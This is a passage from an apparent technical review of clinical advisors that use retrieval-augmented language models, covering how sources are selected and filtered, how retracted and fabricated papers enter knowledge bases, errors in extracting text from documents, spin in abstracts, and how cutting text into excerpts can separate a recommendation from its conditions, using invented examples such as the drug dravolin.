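A fits the patient better and B has better methods, so neither is better on every score and the program keeps both. It drops C because B is better on two scores and equal on the third. A weighted average would give A 0.66 and B 0.67, which hides how different they are.

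A Pareto-optimal claim can be unreliable. A claim with a validity of only 0.11 would stay if no other claim were more relevant. Meanwhile, C might be a second trial that confirms B, and a clinician would want to know about it.

Before this step, SCEPTER merges claims whose wording is at least 80% similar. It looks for contradictions only among claims that are 50% to 80% similar, so it can miss the most direct ones. For example, two twelve-word claims that differ only in "increases" and "reduces" are about 92% similar if every word counts equally. SCEPTER would treat them as duplicates, keep the one with the higher score and list both papers as sources for it.

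Bâra and Oprea tested SCEPTER on 150 cases from a university counselling service. On average, it reduced 576 papers to 53, extracted 69 claims, selected seven and wrote three recommendations. Five psychologists rated its usefulness at 4.9 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for a version that took the 20 claims with the highest weighted averages. Nobody compared the recommendations with a guideline or followed up the students, so the ratings don't establish that the advice was correct. The selection can depend heavily on the settings. In one case, raising the relevance threshold from 0.15 to 0.30 reduced the Pareto-optimal claims from nine to two.

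### Comparing SCEPTER's "strong" label with GRADE

SCEPTER labels a recommendation "strong" if at least two randomized trials or meta-analyses support it. The label is "moderate" if the evidence is mostly observational, and "weak" if the evidence consists mainly of case reports or expert opinion or is otherwise limited. The same evidence can get a very different rating under GRADE.

| Evidence | SCEPTER's label | Likely judgment under GRADE |
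|---|---|---|
| Two small trials with flawed methods and wide margins of error | Strong | Low certainty, normally a conditional recommendation |
| Two trials that show a benefit and three equally good ones that show none | Strong | Reduced certainty because the results are inconsistent |
| Two large, sound trials that show a small benefit and frequent side effects | Strong | High certainty, but a conditional recommendation |
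| Observational studies that link valproate, an epilepsy drug, to birth defects | Moderate | Possibly a strong recommendation against use in pregnancy |
| One sound trial with 20,000 patients | Unclear | Possibly high certainty |

SCEPTER's rule is too generous in the first three cases because it counts studies without accounting for their flaws, the results of other trials or the harms. Two meta-analyses may combine the same trials, in which case the second adds almost nothing. The rule is too strict about valproate, since nobody could ethically assign pregnant women to take it in a trial.

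The two systems also use the word "strong" differently, SCEPTER to describe the evidence and GRADE to describe the advice. Clinicians who know GRADE and see "strong" in SCEPTER are likely to assume that a panel has weighed the benefits and harms. A label such as "supported by two or more trials" would be more accurate.

### Experiments that changed the sources

DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demo: Guide-RAG*, tested how the choice of sources affects answers about long COVID, a condition with more than 200 reported symptoms and little settled evidence on treatment. They compared six set-ups:

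- GPT-4o with no documents
- one US consensus guideline
- that guideline and three systematic reviews
- 110 of the guideline's references
- PubMed, including the full papers in PubMed Central
- a web search limited to peer-reviewed publications

A long COVID specialist wrote 20 questions, and GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs. The guideline with three reviews won 57.5% to 65% of its overall comparisons. These covered only four set-ups because the overall score required retrieved text, which the first and last set-ups lacked. PubMed did slightly better on relevance, winning 50% to 52.5%.

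These margins are small for 20 questions. A 65% win rate is 13 wins out of 20, and a fair coin gives at least 13 heads in 20 flips about 13% of the time. The researchers did not check GPT-4o's verdicts against human ones. They also used a different retrieval method for PubMed, so the collection may not fully explain the difference.

In one answer, the system used PubMed as its source and recommended exercise training, which can make long COVID symptoms worse. It relied on a review article that had adopted treatments used for other diseases. A filter that accepted all reviews would have let this article through. When the system used the guideline and three systematic reviews instead, it advised tailoring any activity to the patient.

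In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) wrote 130 questions from 13 American Academy of Neurology guidelines. Half asked for facts and half described a patient. They put each question to each system four times, and neurologists rated the answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong. Access to the guidelines raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 60% to 87% and cut its share of wrong answers from 12% to 4%. A model with open web search answered 67% correctly.

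*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) then tested three models from the search company Perplexity, with open web search and with search limited to two sites, the academy's and its journals'. Two medical products, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, answered the same questions. Prof. Valmed was the first chatbot of this kind certified as a medical device in Europe, and *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* (Kirschner, Epping and colleagues, 2026) tested it in June 2025.

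| System | Correct with its usual sources | Correct with two approved sites |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Perplexity Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Perplexity Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |
| OpenEvidence | 82% | not tested |
| Prof. Valmed | 76% | not tested |

The restriction helped the weakest model most. For that model, answers that cited a blog, news site or other nonprofessional source had half the odds of a better rating, while source type had no significant effect for the strongest model. With the restriction, the two stronger models gave more correct answers, mostly because fewer answers were incomplete or slightly inaccurate. Their share of wrong answers hardly changed.

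The results probably overstate what a list of approved sites would achieve elsewhere, because the questions came from guidelines on the two sites. Masanneck and colleagues suggest using the same questions with European guidelines as the approved source. Prof. Valmed, which its maker says uses a curated database of guidelines, studies and regulators' documents, did about as well as the basic Perplexity model limited to two sites, so curation alone does not ensure a high score. The questions were already public when Prof. Valmed was tested, so its underlying model may have seen them in training.

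### Small curated collections and broad ones

The best evidence for using a small collection is the neurology result, where restricting the search raised the share of correct answers by 8 to 18 percentage points in all three models. In the exam tests by Sun and colleagues, papers that only resembled the question made several small models perform worse, which shows why restricting the search can help. Current models are much stronger and may be harder to mislead.

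However, a small collection does not always help. Shen and colleagues gave a model excerpts from their 841 guidelines and tested it on four sets of questions, mostly about diagnosis. Its average score rose only from 53.3% to 54.1%, and on questions built from published case reports it fell from 32.7% to 31.9%. The system supplied only three short excerpts per question, so better retrieval might have helped more.

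A broad collection should be most useful for rare conditions, new evidence and findings that contradict current guidance. A disease with 40 known patients may have case reports but no guideline, and a trial published last month cannot be in a guideline from last year. There is little direct evidence for this advantage. PubMed's small lead on relevance in the long COVID study could be due to chance. OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature broadly, did about equally well on factual questions and patient cases, while all the Perplexity set-ups did worse on cases than on factual questions. But OpenEvidence's methods are secret, so its broad coverage may not explain the difference.

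The neurology tests could not have shown much benefit from a broad collection, because a guideline contained the answer to every question. A fairer test would include conditions that no guideline covers and questions whose answers have changed since the last guideline.

Until such tests exist, builders can combine the two approaches. Tziakouri and Menolascina's advisor searches PubMed only when no guideline matches, which reduces noise but misses new trials that contradict an existing guideline. Searching both guidelines and PubMed every time would find those trials, provided each excerpt is labeled with its study type, date and issuer.

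Builders should also check what their filters remove. If an expert reads 100 randomly chosen rejected documents and finds none that should have been kept, the true share of wrongly rejected documents could still be as high as 3%. For the 37,129 documents that Shen and colleagues removed, that would be about 1,100 documents, more than the 841 they kept.

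## Retracted and fabricated papers in the knowledge base

A paper can pass every quality filter and still be retracted years later. A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper, usually because of serious errors or made-up data. The main databases add the notice to their records, but it doesn't appear in copies that an advisor's builder has already downloaded.

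### How a retraction spreads

The journal publishes a retraction notice as a separate article. One from *JMIR Dermatology*, *Retraction* (2026), has its own DOI (a permanent number for an online document) and PubMed number. The publisher marks the original paper and reports the change to Crossref, the organization that registers DOIs for most academic publishers. PubMed adds a warning to the original record. Retraction Watch, a news site that follows retractions, enters them by hand in a database that is now part of Crossref. The database held more than 48,000 retractions in April 2024 (Retraction Watch, 2024).

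None of these steps changes a copy that someone has already downloaded. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes the case of a 2021 paper on tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, that its journal retracted on 12 May 2025. The journal's site and PubMed both displayed a red warning, but SciSpace, an AI research tool, still offered the original PDF. When the librarians asked its chat function about a retraction, it replied that the paper did not discuss one, which was accurate because the paper was written before the retraction.

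A newer copy of a retracted paper does not always help. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay uploaded a retracted paper to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM. All three summarized it without a warning, even when the version had "RETRACTED" printed across the page. Cutting the text into excerpts can also separate the retraction label from the findings, as with the replacement notice in the *GRADE Handbook*.

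Software can also lose the retraction label between the database and the answer. Tay found that the AI assistants in two library tools, Scite and Primo, could summarize a retracted paper with no warning, even though the tools' own records correctly marked it as retracted. A third tool, Undermind, gave the warning for a paper whose stored title included the word "RETRACTED" but not for one whose stored title lacked it.

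### Tests with retracted papers

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers. Ten were the most cited retracted papers of all, and five were the most recent retractions as of 23 May 2025. For each paper, the researchers asked for:

- an overview of publications on the paper's keywords
- relevant articles on the same topic
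- a summary of the paper
- whether the journal had retracted it
- why the journal had retracted it

The researchers asked each tool every question twice and counted vague phrases such as "heavily criticized" as wrong. In the table, an overview is unflagged if it included the retracted paper without a warning in reply to either of the first two questions.

| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 papers) | Unflagged in overviews (of 15) | Rating changed on repeat (of 75 questions) |
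|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |

The three tools at the bottom are the ones made for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on stored databases that they rarely synchronize with PubMed, while general chatbots can find news of a retraction on the web. The SciSpace reply about tamoxifen fits this explanation, although the study could not confirm it.

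The overview figures are harder to interpret because a tool that failed to find the retracted paper counted the same as one that deliberately excluded it. The researchers later tested newer versions of the tools on papers that had not been retracted, and these versions found the expected paper in up to 90% of cases. That result does not establish how often the original versions missed a paper by accident.

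OpenEvidence was tested separately because it covers only medicine. It did well in the overviews but gave fully correct answers for just 2 of 13 papers (15%), according to the abstract Labenbacher and colleagues first submitted. The overviews matter more to clinicians, since few people ask about a retraction they have no reason to suspect.

All these results come from free versions tested between June and September 2025, including Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5, which their makers have since replaced. No published study appears to have repeated the test with the tools of late 2026. The sample of 15 papers is also small and unusual. Even if it were random, ChatGPT 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%.

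A larger test shows that a model can avoid retracted papers and still be unreliable. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked three models which study had reached the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about 46. Grok 3 based 69 answers on them and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-v3 based only one answer on a retracted paper, but 82 of its answers cited studies that did not exist.

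The best evidence that retraction data helps comes from before-and-after results for one research tool, Consensus. In June 2025, reporters asked four tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web searches and Retraction Watch. In August it still cited five of the papers, so even several sources together leave gaps. Labenbacher and colleagues tested the July version of Consensus, so their poor result may predate the change.

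### An invented disease

Checking a register of retractions won't reveal a bad paper that nobody has retracted yet. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review).

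Both preprints contained many signs that they were fake. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), published under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep, reports an accuracy of 92% and states that "this entire paper is made up". *Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, describes a randomized trial in "fifty made-up individuals". It lists the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and thanks a foundation named after a character from *The Simpsons*.

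These admissions are in the body of the papers, not the abstracts, so a collection of only titles and abstracts, like the *PHO-Agents* corpus, would store the claims without the admissions. A filter based on study design would also rank the second preprint highly as a randomized trial.

Microsoft's Copilot described the invented disease bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024, and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. These answers appeared so soon after the first posts about the disease that they more likely came from live web search than from training. An advisor that searches the web or imports preprints could pick up a fake paper in the same way. But when Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots raised the disease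 after ruling out more common causes, she recalls in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

The claim then entered a peer-reviewed journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes and called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition. An advisor that excluded preprints would still have picked up the claim from this paper. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made the chatbots treat the disease as more credible, but she did not measure the effect.

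The journal retracted that article in March 2026. The preprint server withdrew the supposed trial on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it, according to the notice attached to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* (2024). Older copies of both papers still circulate without a warning.

Peer review has also let through a condition that began as satire. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that in August 2025 the journal *Medicine* retracted a case report of a man with his heart in his abdomen. Critics believed its images came from a satirical 2015 paper. The journal published the retraction notice a week after Retraction Watch's first article about the report, so a check of the knowledge base for retractions could have caught it quickly.

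### Real papers with fabricated references

A paper may be genuine and still cite studies that do not exist. In *Fabricated citations*, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues checked 2,471,758 papers from PubMed Central. Of the papers' 125.6 million references, 97.1 million had a PubMed number that software could check, according to HealthDay (2026). The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, ThePrint reports, or about one in 24,000 of the references checked.

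The share of PubMed-indexed papers containing fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread, but the analysis could not establish the cause.

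The true numbers are probably higher. A nonexistent study has no PubMed number, so the audit could detect a fake reference only if the reference listed a wrong number. The researchers also did not estimate how many fakes their software missed, according to Practical Neurology.

Topaz explains in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that a fake reference can arise when an author writes a statement and then asks an AI tool for a source to support it. The statement may be true, but nothing supports it. Suppose a paper claims that a drug is safe in kidney disease and cites an invented trial. An advisor that stores this claim will cite the paper. Because the paper exists, a clinician who checks only that citation, and not the paper's own references, will find nothing wrong.

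Topaz warns that such references will end up in guidelines, and Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Citation integrity in the AI era* that these references may distort risk estimates and recommendations. Both statements are warnings, not counts of affected guidelines. Journals have done little so far. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected, while CBS News reports that none of the errors had led to a correction or retraction.

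Builders therefore need to check the references behind important claims themselves. The software should compare the title as well as the identifier, because the identifier may belong to another paper. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations and judged 13 of DeepSeek's 39 to be fabricated. A retracted paper would also have passed this check, which only established whether the cited papers existed.

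### A retraction sweep

Builders should check everything in the knowledge base against current retraction records whenever they add documents, and then on a fixed schedule. If the scheduled checks are monthly, a retracted paper can stay in use for up to a month after the records list it.

1. Store the DOI and PubMed number of each document with every excerpt from it. If a PDF has neither in its file data, software can look for a DOI in the text or search by title and authors. Link preprints to their journal versions, since each has its own DOI and a notice about one may not appear on the other.
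2. Look up every document in PubMed, in the Retraction Watch data and, for important papers, on the publisher's site. Match the number of the retracted paper, not the number of the notice.
3. Record whether the search found a retraction, found none or failed. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of AI answers in orthodontics, makes a similar distinction when it checks citations. A program that treats a network error as "no retraction" will clear papers that it never checked.
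4. Have a person read any correction or expression of concern. Publishers use these labels for anything from a misspelt name to doubts about the data.
5. Take every excerpt of a retracted paper out of the search, along with duplicates, saved summaries and stored answers. Keep the identifiers on a blocklist so that the next download doesn't restore the paper.
6. Find the reviews and guidelines that relied on the paper.

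Checking one register of retractions is not enough. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, told MIT Technology Review that a comprehensive database would need more resources than anyone has, because accurate entries require manual work. The company Elicit removed papers that OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, marked as retracted, but acknowledged that it was still adding other sources.

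### Evidence that depends on a retracted paper

Removing a trial does not remove its influence on a review. Suppose a review combines three trials of hyaluronic acid after tooth extraction. The first, with 50% of the weight, found that healing took 4 days less. The second, with 30%, found 1 day less, and the third, with 20%, found no difference. The combined result is

0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.3 days.

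If the journal retracts the first trial, the other two trials have 60% and 40% of the weight, and the benefit falls to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 days. The review in the knowledge base still gives 2.3 days, and no register lists the review as retracted.

A guideline panel may then cite only the review. A search for documents that cite the trial would miss that guideline, so the builder has to follow citations for at least two steps. If 40 papers cite the trial and 20 more cite each of those, the second step could include 800 papers. Limiting the search to reviews and guidelines already in the knowledge base makes it manageable. Tay also mentions the Feet of Clay detector, which can find papers that cite many retracted works.

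A document that cites a retracted paper does not always depend on it, since authors may cite a paper in passing or because it was retracted. Someone has to read the citing passage and, for a review, check whether the retracted trial contributed to the combined result. A builder cannot rewrite a panel's recommendation, and deleting it could remove advice that a dozen other trials support. It is better to label the recommendation as relying partly on a retracted trial and ask the issuer whether it still stands.

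### Labelling and deletion

Excluding retracted papers from a clinical advisor's search by default is safer than labeling them. A label protects patients only if it appears in the answer, and in Tay's tests it often did not. Tay also recommends excluding them by default and, where a system must retrieve one, using ordinary code to add the word "retracted" instead of relying on the language model to do so.

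Deleting a retracted paper can cause problems when people still ask about it. Labenbacher and colleagues' sample includes the 1998 *Lancet* paper that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. If a parent mentions that paper and a doctor asks the advisor about it, the search finds nothing and the model has to rely on its training. A short record with the paper's title, the date of retraction and the reason would give the model the facts about the retraction without the discredited findings.

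The sample also includes a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet. The journal retracted the paper in 2018 over flaws in how some participants were assigned to diet groups, and published a corrected analysis with similar results. Deleting the first version without adding the second would remove a large and useful trial, so the retraction record should link to any replacement.

Neither method changes what a model learned in training. Labenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend checking answers after the model has written them, for example by looking up each reference in a retraction register. That would catch a citation of the vaccine paper, but not the paper's claim repeated without a reference.

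## Extracting results and recommendations from documents

After a builder chooses sources and removes retracted papers, a program must prepare the files so that software can search them properly. It reads the layout of each file, finds the sections, discards some of them and cuts the rest into excerpts. Any of these steps can turn a correct recommendation into a wrong or incomplete one.

### Reading the layout

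An XML file labels each heading, paragraph and table cell. A PDF mostly records the position of each character on the page, so software has to work out which characters form a word, a column or a table row.

*Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built from 300 NICE guidelines. Its developers converted NICE's XML files to Markdown, a text format with simple marks for headings, lists and tables. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses guidelines from many issuers, which were converted from PDF to plain text. Plain text keeps the words in a table but does not mark its rows and columns.

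The invented examples below show typical errors.

| On the page | In the extracted text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A table with doses for normal, reduced and very poor kidney function | "40 mg 10 mg avoid" | The doses have lost their column headings |
| "5 mg", with a raised 1 after the 5 that refers to a footnote | "51 mg" | The dose is about ten times too high |
| "0.5 mg" in a poor scan | "05 mg" | A reader may take the dose as 5 mg |
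| "100 µg" | "100 mg" | The dose is a thousand times too high |
| An asterisk that leads to "not in pregnancy" | An asterisk, with the warning in another excerpt | The exception is missing |
| A flowchart | The words in the boxes, without the arrows | The order of the steps is missing |
| Two columns of text | Lines that run across both columns | Two recommendations are mixed together |

Software can extract a dose in micrograms as milligrams because some fonts store the symbol µ under the code for the letter m. The page looks right to a person, but the software copies an m. Running two extraction programs and comparing every number would catch some extraction errors, though both programs might misread a raised footnote mark as the same digit.

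Builders rarely report how often such errors happen. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, used software to extract the prose from four European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines. They avoided many of these errors by entering the tables, figures and boxes by hand and checking each one against the PDF. Their collection has 231 of these items, or nearly 60 per guideline, even though it covers only selected sections. A collection of 300 similar guidelines would have more than 17,000.

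Their system needs accurate text because it uses the stored guidelines to check claims a model has written from memory. If a stored threshold is wrong, the system may change a correct claim to a wrong one. A physician confirmed 59 different errors in the model's claims, most of them in details that poor extraction also tends to damage. Of the 59, 25 were wrong numbers, such as a shifted cut-off or dose, and 22 misstated a recommendation's strength or direction, or the grade of its evidence.

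### Tables and figures

Some builders leave out tables and figures. *Improving accuracy of GPT-3/4 results on biomedical data* describes a lymphoma system built from 1,868 full papers. Its builders removed the figures, tables, references and authors' disclosures. Trial reports often give side-effect rates in a table, so a system like this can lack those rates even when it has the rest of the paper. Without the disclosures, it also cannot warn a clinician that a paper's authors had financial ties to a drug's manufacturer.

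In 2024, Kresevic and colleagues made an early attempt to keep the tables in hepatitis C guidelines by reformatting them for a language model to read. Accuracy rose from 43% to 99%, according to Lewis and colleagues. That gain includes the effect of giving the model the guidelines at all, so it does not show how much the tables contributed.

The builder can preserve a table by storing each row as a sentence that repeats the column headings, such as "Drug A, severe kidney disease: 10 mg once daily", and adding the text of each footnote to every row it applies to. A flowchart needs more work because its labels alone, such as "Fever?", "Yes", "No" and "Start antibiotics", don't establish which answer leads to treatment. A person, or a model that can process images, has to rewrite the chart as a series of if-then rules.

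Figures can also help a system find relevant text. In *Beyond text*, Venkatesh, Sudhakaran and Om Kumar (2026) indexed about 82,000 figure captions and 1.1 million text excerpts from PubMed Central. Their system compares each question with the captions and images to find relevant figures, then raises the scores of text excerpts from the same papers. It gives the language model both the captions and the text.

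The improvement was small. The average word overlap between the answers and an expert's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.407 to 0.414, and a measure of how high the first relevant excerpt ranked rose from 0.833 to 0.836. Word overlap is also a weak test of safety, since an answer with a wrong dose can share nearly all its words with the correct one. Because the model reads captions, it would get little information from a flowchart captioned "Treatment of acute gout".

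Other systems, such as ColPali, store an image of each page instead of extracting its text. Venkatesh and colleagues write that this preserves tables and charts that text-only programs often omit, but can require much more computing and storage.

### Which sections to keep

Most files contain text that no clinician needs. In *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, Sarvari, Al-fagih and colleagues (2025) used 9,559 articles from StatPearls, a medical reference work. They removed licences, credits, publishing details and reference lists. This reduces noise, but without the references a builder cannot trace which articles relied on a retracted trial. Publishing details can include the date of the last revision, which a builder needs in order to find outdated advice.

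Keeping only results and recommendations removes information about who was studied, how reliable the findings are, and what harms occurred. Suppose a trial finds that hyaluronic acid shortens healing after a tooth extraction by two days. According to the methods section, the dentists excluded smokers and people with diabetes, and patients knew which treatment they had received. According to the discussion, a fifth of the patients missed the final visit. A supplementary table lists three allergic reactions. If the builder stores only the main result, a dentist who asks about a smoker with diabetes will get the same answer as one who asks about a healthy 25-year-old.

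A guideline's recommendations also depend on text elsewhere in the document. A panel may recommend a drug for "high-risk patients" and define that group in an earlier chapter. The reasons for the advice usually follow it, and they help a clinician judge whether it applies to an unusual patient.

If the builder keeps these other sections, the system needs the section labels described earlier. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract recommendations from guidelines, including one from NICE on nerve transfer surgery for people with paralysed arms. The model extracted a statement that all patients need long-term rehabilitation. The advice is sensible, but it appeared under "Committee comments", so the reviewers counted its extraction as an error.

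Even a full paper may lack information about harms. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, part of the current standard for reporting randomized trials, cites a review of 133 trial reports from 2006 and 2007. Of these, 27% gave no information on severe adverse events and 48% gave none on patients who left the trial because of one. An extraction program should record "not reported" when a paper gives no information on harms, because a model could treat a blank field as evidence that the treatment caused none.

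### What abstracts leave out

A collection of abstracts, like the *PHO-Agents* corpus described earlier, leaves out even more. *Evaluating the completeness of the reporting of abstracts* examined trials in ten nursing journals. Fewer than a third of the abstracts published since 2009 gave details of the randomization, and many lacked information on blinding and harms. A model that reads only such an abstract lacks the information needed to tell whether the trial was sound.

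Full papers are harder to collect than abstracts and cost more to process. *Affinage*, which describes a system that summarizes what genes do, compared summaries based on abstracts with summaries based on full text. The system's builders could get the full text of only about 46% of the papers. Reading it produced 1,075 findings instead of 925, or 16% more, but used about 15 times as many tokens. Another model rated the two sets of summaries about equal. Abstracts may be good enough for describing a gene, but the answer to a clinical question can depend on a single detail that an abstract may leave out.

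Abstracts can also disagree with the full report. *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017) covers 17 studies, in which the rate of inconsistency ranged from 4% to 78%, with a median of 39%. In the four studies that counted major inconsistencies separately, the median rate of these was 19%.

These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary papers. Eleven of the 17 studies, including all four that counted major inconsistencies, compared conference abstracts with papers published later. Researchers may have added patients or changed their analysis in the meantime. The rate can be lower when an abstract and its paper come out together. In a study of 400 articles in psychology journals, 13% of the abstracts contradicted the article or included something not in it.

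Conference abstracts should be labelled separately because their numbers often change. *Prepublication abstract-only reports compared with full-text manuscripts for randomised controlled trials* compared 77 early abstracts on inflammatory bowel disease with the final papers. The outcome figures matched for 39 abstracts, differed for 18 and were missing from the other 20. The conclusions matched for 75, so a search for changed conclusions would have missed most of the changed numbers.

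### Spin

An abstract can mislead even when every number in it is correct. Researchers call reporting "spin" when it makes a treatment look better than the results justify. For example, an abstract may describe a failed result as "encouraging" or emphasize a secondary outcome that happened to improve.

Spin is common in trials that did not show a clear benefit. Li and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which Boutron and colleagues examined 72 trials whose main result was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it. Spin appeared in the conclusions of 58% of the trials' abstracts and in the results of 38%. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found spin in 35 of 66 abstracts (53%) of similar trials in allergy and immunology. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* reports spin in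 25 of 71 trials (35%) of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer.

Rates of spin vary with the field and with how researchers define it. The review *Spin in dental publications* found rates from 30% to 86%. Systematic reviews also had spin, and one of the most common kinds was leaving out a treatment's adverse effects. An advisor that gives reviews more weight than single trials can therefore still miss harms.

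*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how spin affects language models. It used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had found no significant benefit, and versions that other researchers had rewritten without spin. One trial compared two breast cancer drugs. The cancer took a median of 5.4 months to progress with treatment A and 3.4 months with comparator B, but the difference was well within the range of chance. The original abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B, and the rewritten one that A was not more effective. A program that extracts only the conclusion would store different claims from the two versions.

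The researchers asked 22 models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely each treatment was to benefit patients. In an earlier study, human experts had given ratings 0.71 points higher when the abstract contained spin. Every model's ratings rose by more than that. The models also passed the spin on when they wrote plain-language summaries. Three models then rated the treatments from these summaries, and their scores were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had spin. Some of that difference may come from the three rating models, since they were also susceptible to spin.

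When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 97%. But even models that were good at detecting spin gave higher ratings to the abstracts that had it. Yun and colleagues found that suitable prompts could reduce this effect. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

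During extraction, a program can record a trial's main outcome, its result and the margin of error separately from the paper's conclusion, and a model can add a warning if the conclusion does not match the result.

### Cutting a recommendation into excerpts

The next step divides the remaining text into excerpts. Consider this recommendation for an invented drug, dravolin, from a section called "Dravolin for acute gout":

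> We recommend dravolin 40 mg twice daily for five days in adults with acute gout. If eGFR is below 30, give 10 mg once daily. Do not use dravolin in patients taking ciclosporin.

The eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate) measures how well the kidneys work, and a value below 30 means severe kidney disease. The drug ciclosporin suppresses the immune system. The table shows three ways to cut the text. Real excerpts are much longer than 20 words, but the same errors occur wherever a boundary falls inside a recommendation.

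| Method | First excerpt | Second excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Every 20 words | We recommend dravolin 40 mg twice daily for five days in adults with acute gout. If eGFR is below 30, | give 10 mg once daily. Do not use dravolin in patients taking ciclosporin. |
| Every 20 words, with an overlap of 4 | We recommend dravolin 40 mg twice daily for five days in adults with acute gout. If eGFR is below 30, | eGFR is below 30, give 10 mg once daily. Do not use dravolin in patients taking ciclosporin. |
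| By section | Dravolin for acute gout. We recommend dravolin 40 mg twice daily for five days in adults with acute gout. If eGFR is below 30, give 10 mg once daily. Do not use dravolin in patients taking ciclosporin. | None |

Suppose a doctor asks for the dose of dravolin in acute gout, and the patient has an eGFR of 25 and takes ciclosporin. The first excerpt matches the question best. If the system retrieves only that one, the model receives "40 mg twice daily" and half a sentence about the kidneys. It may then recommend eight times the daily dose for this kidney function, even though the patient should not take the drug at all.

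With the simple cut, the second excerpt is also dangerous by itself. It gives a dose of 10 mg without the condition, so a patient with healthy kidneys could get an eighth of the right dose. It also omits the phrase "We recommend", which marks the advice as strong.

The overlap repairs the kidney rule in the second excerpt but leaves the first excerpt unchanged. An overlap protects only sentences that cross a boundary, and the ciclosporin warning is too far from the first dose for the overlap to bring them together.

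Cutting by section keeps the whole recommendation together, but the excerpt would still leave out the warning if the panel had put it in a separate chapter on drug interactions. The builder would then have to copy the warning into the excerpt or link the two passages so that retrieving one also retrieves the other.

*Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes another option, called "small2big". The system searches 128-token excerpts, which can match a question precisely, but gives the model the 256-token passage around the matching excerpt. A search for the dravolin dose could match the first sentence and return all three.

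### Fixed lengths and section boundaries in practice

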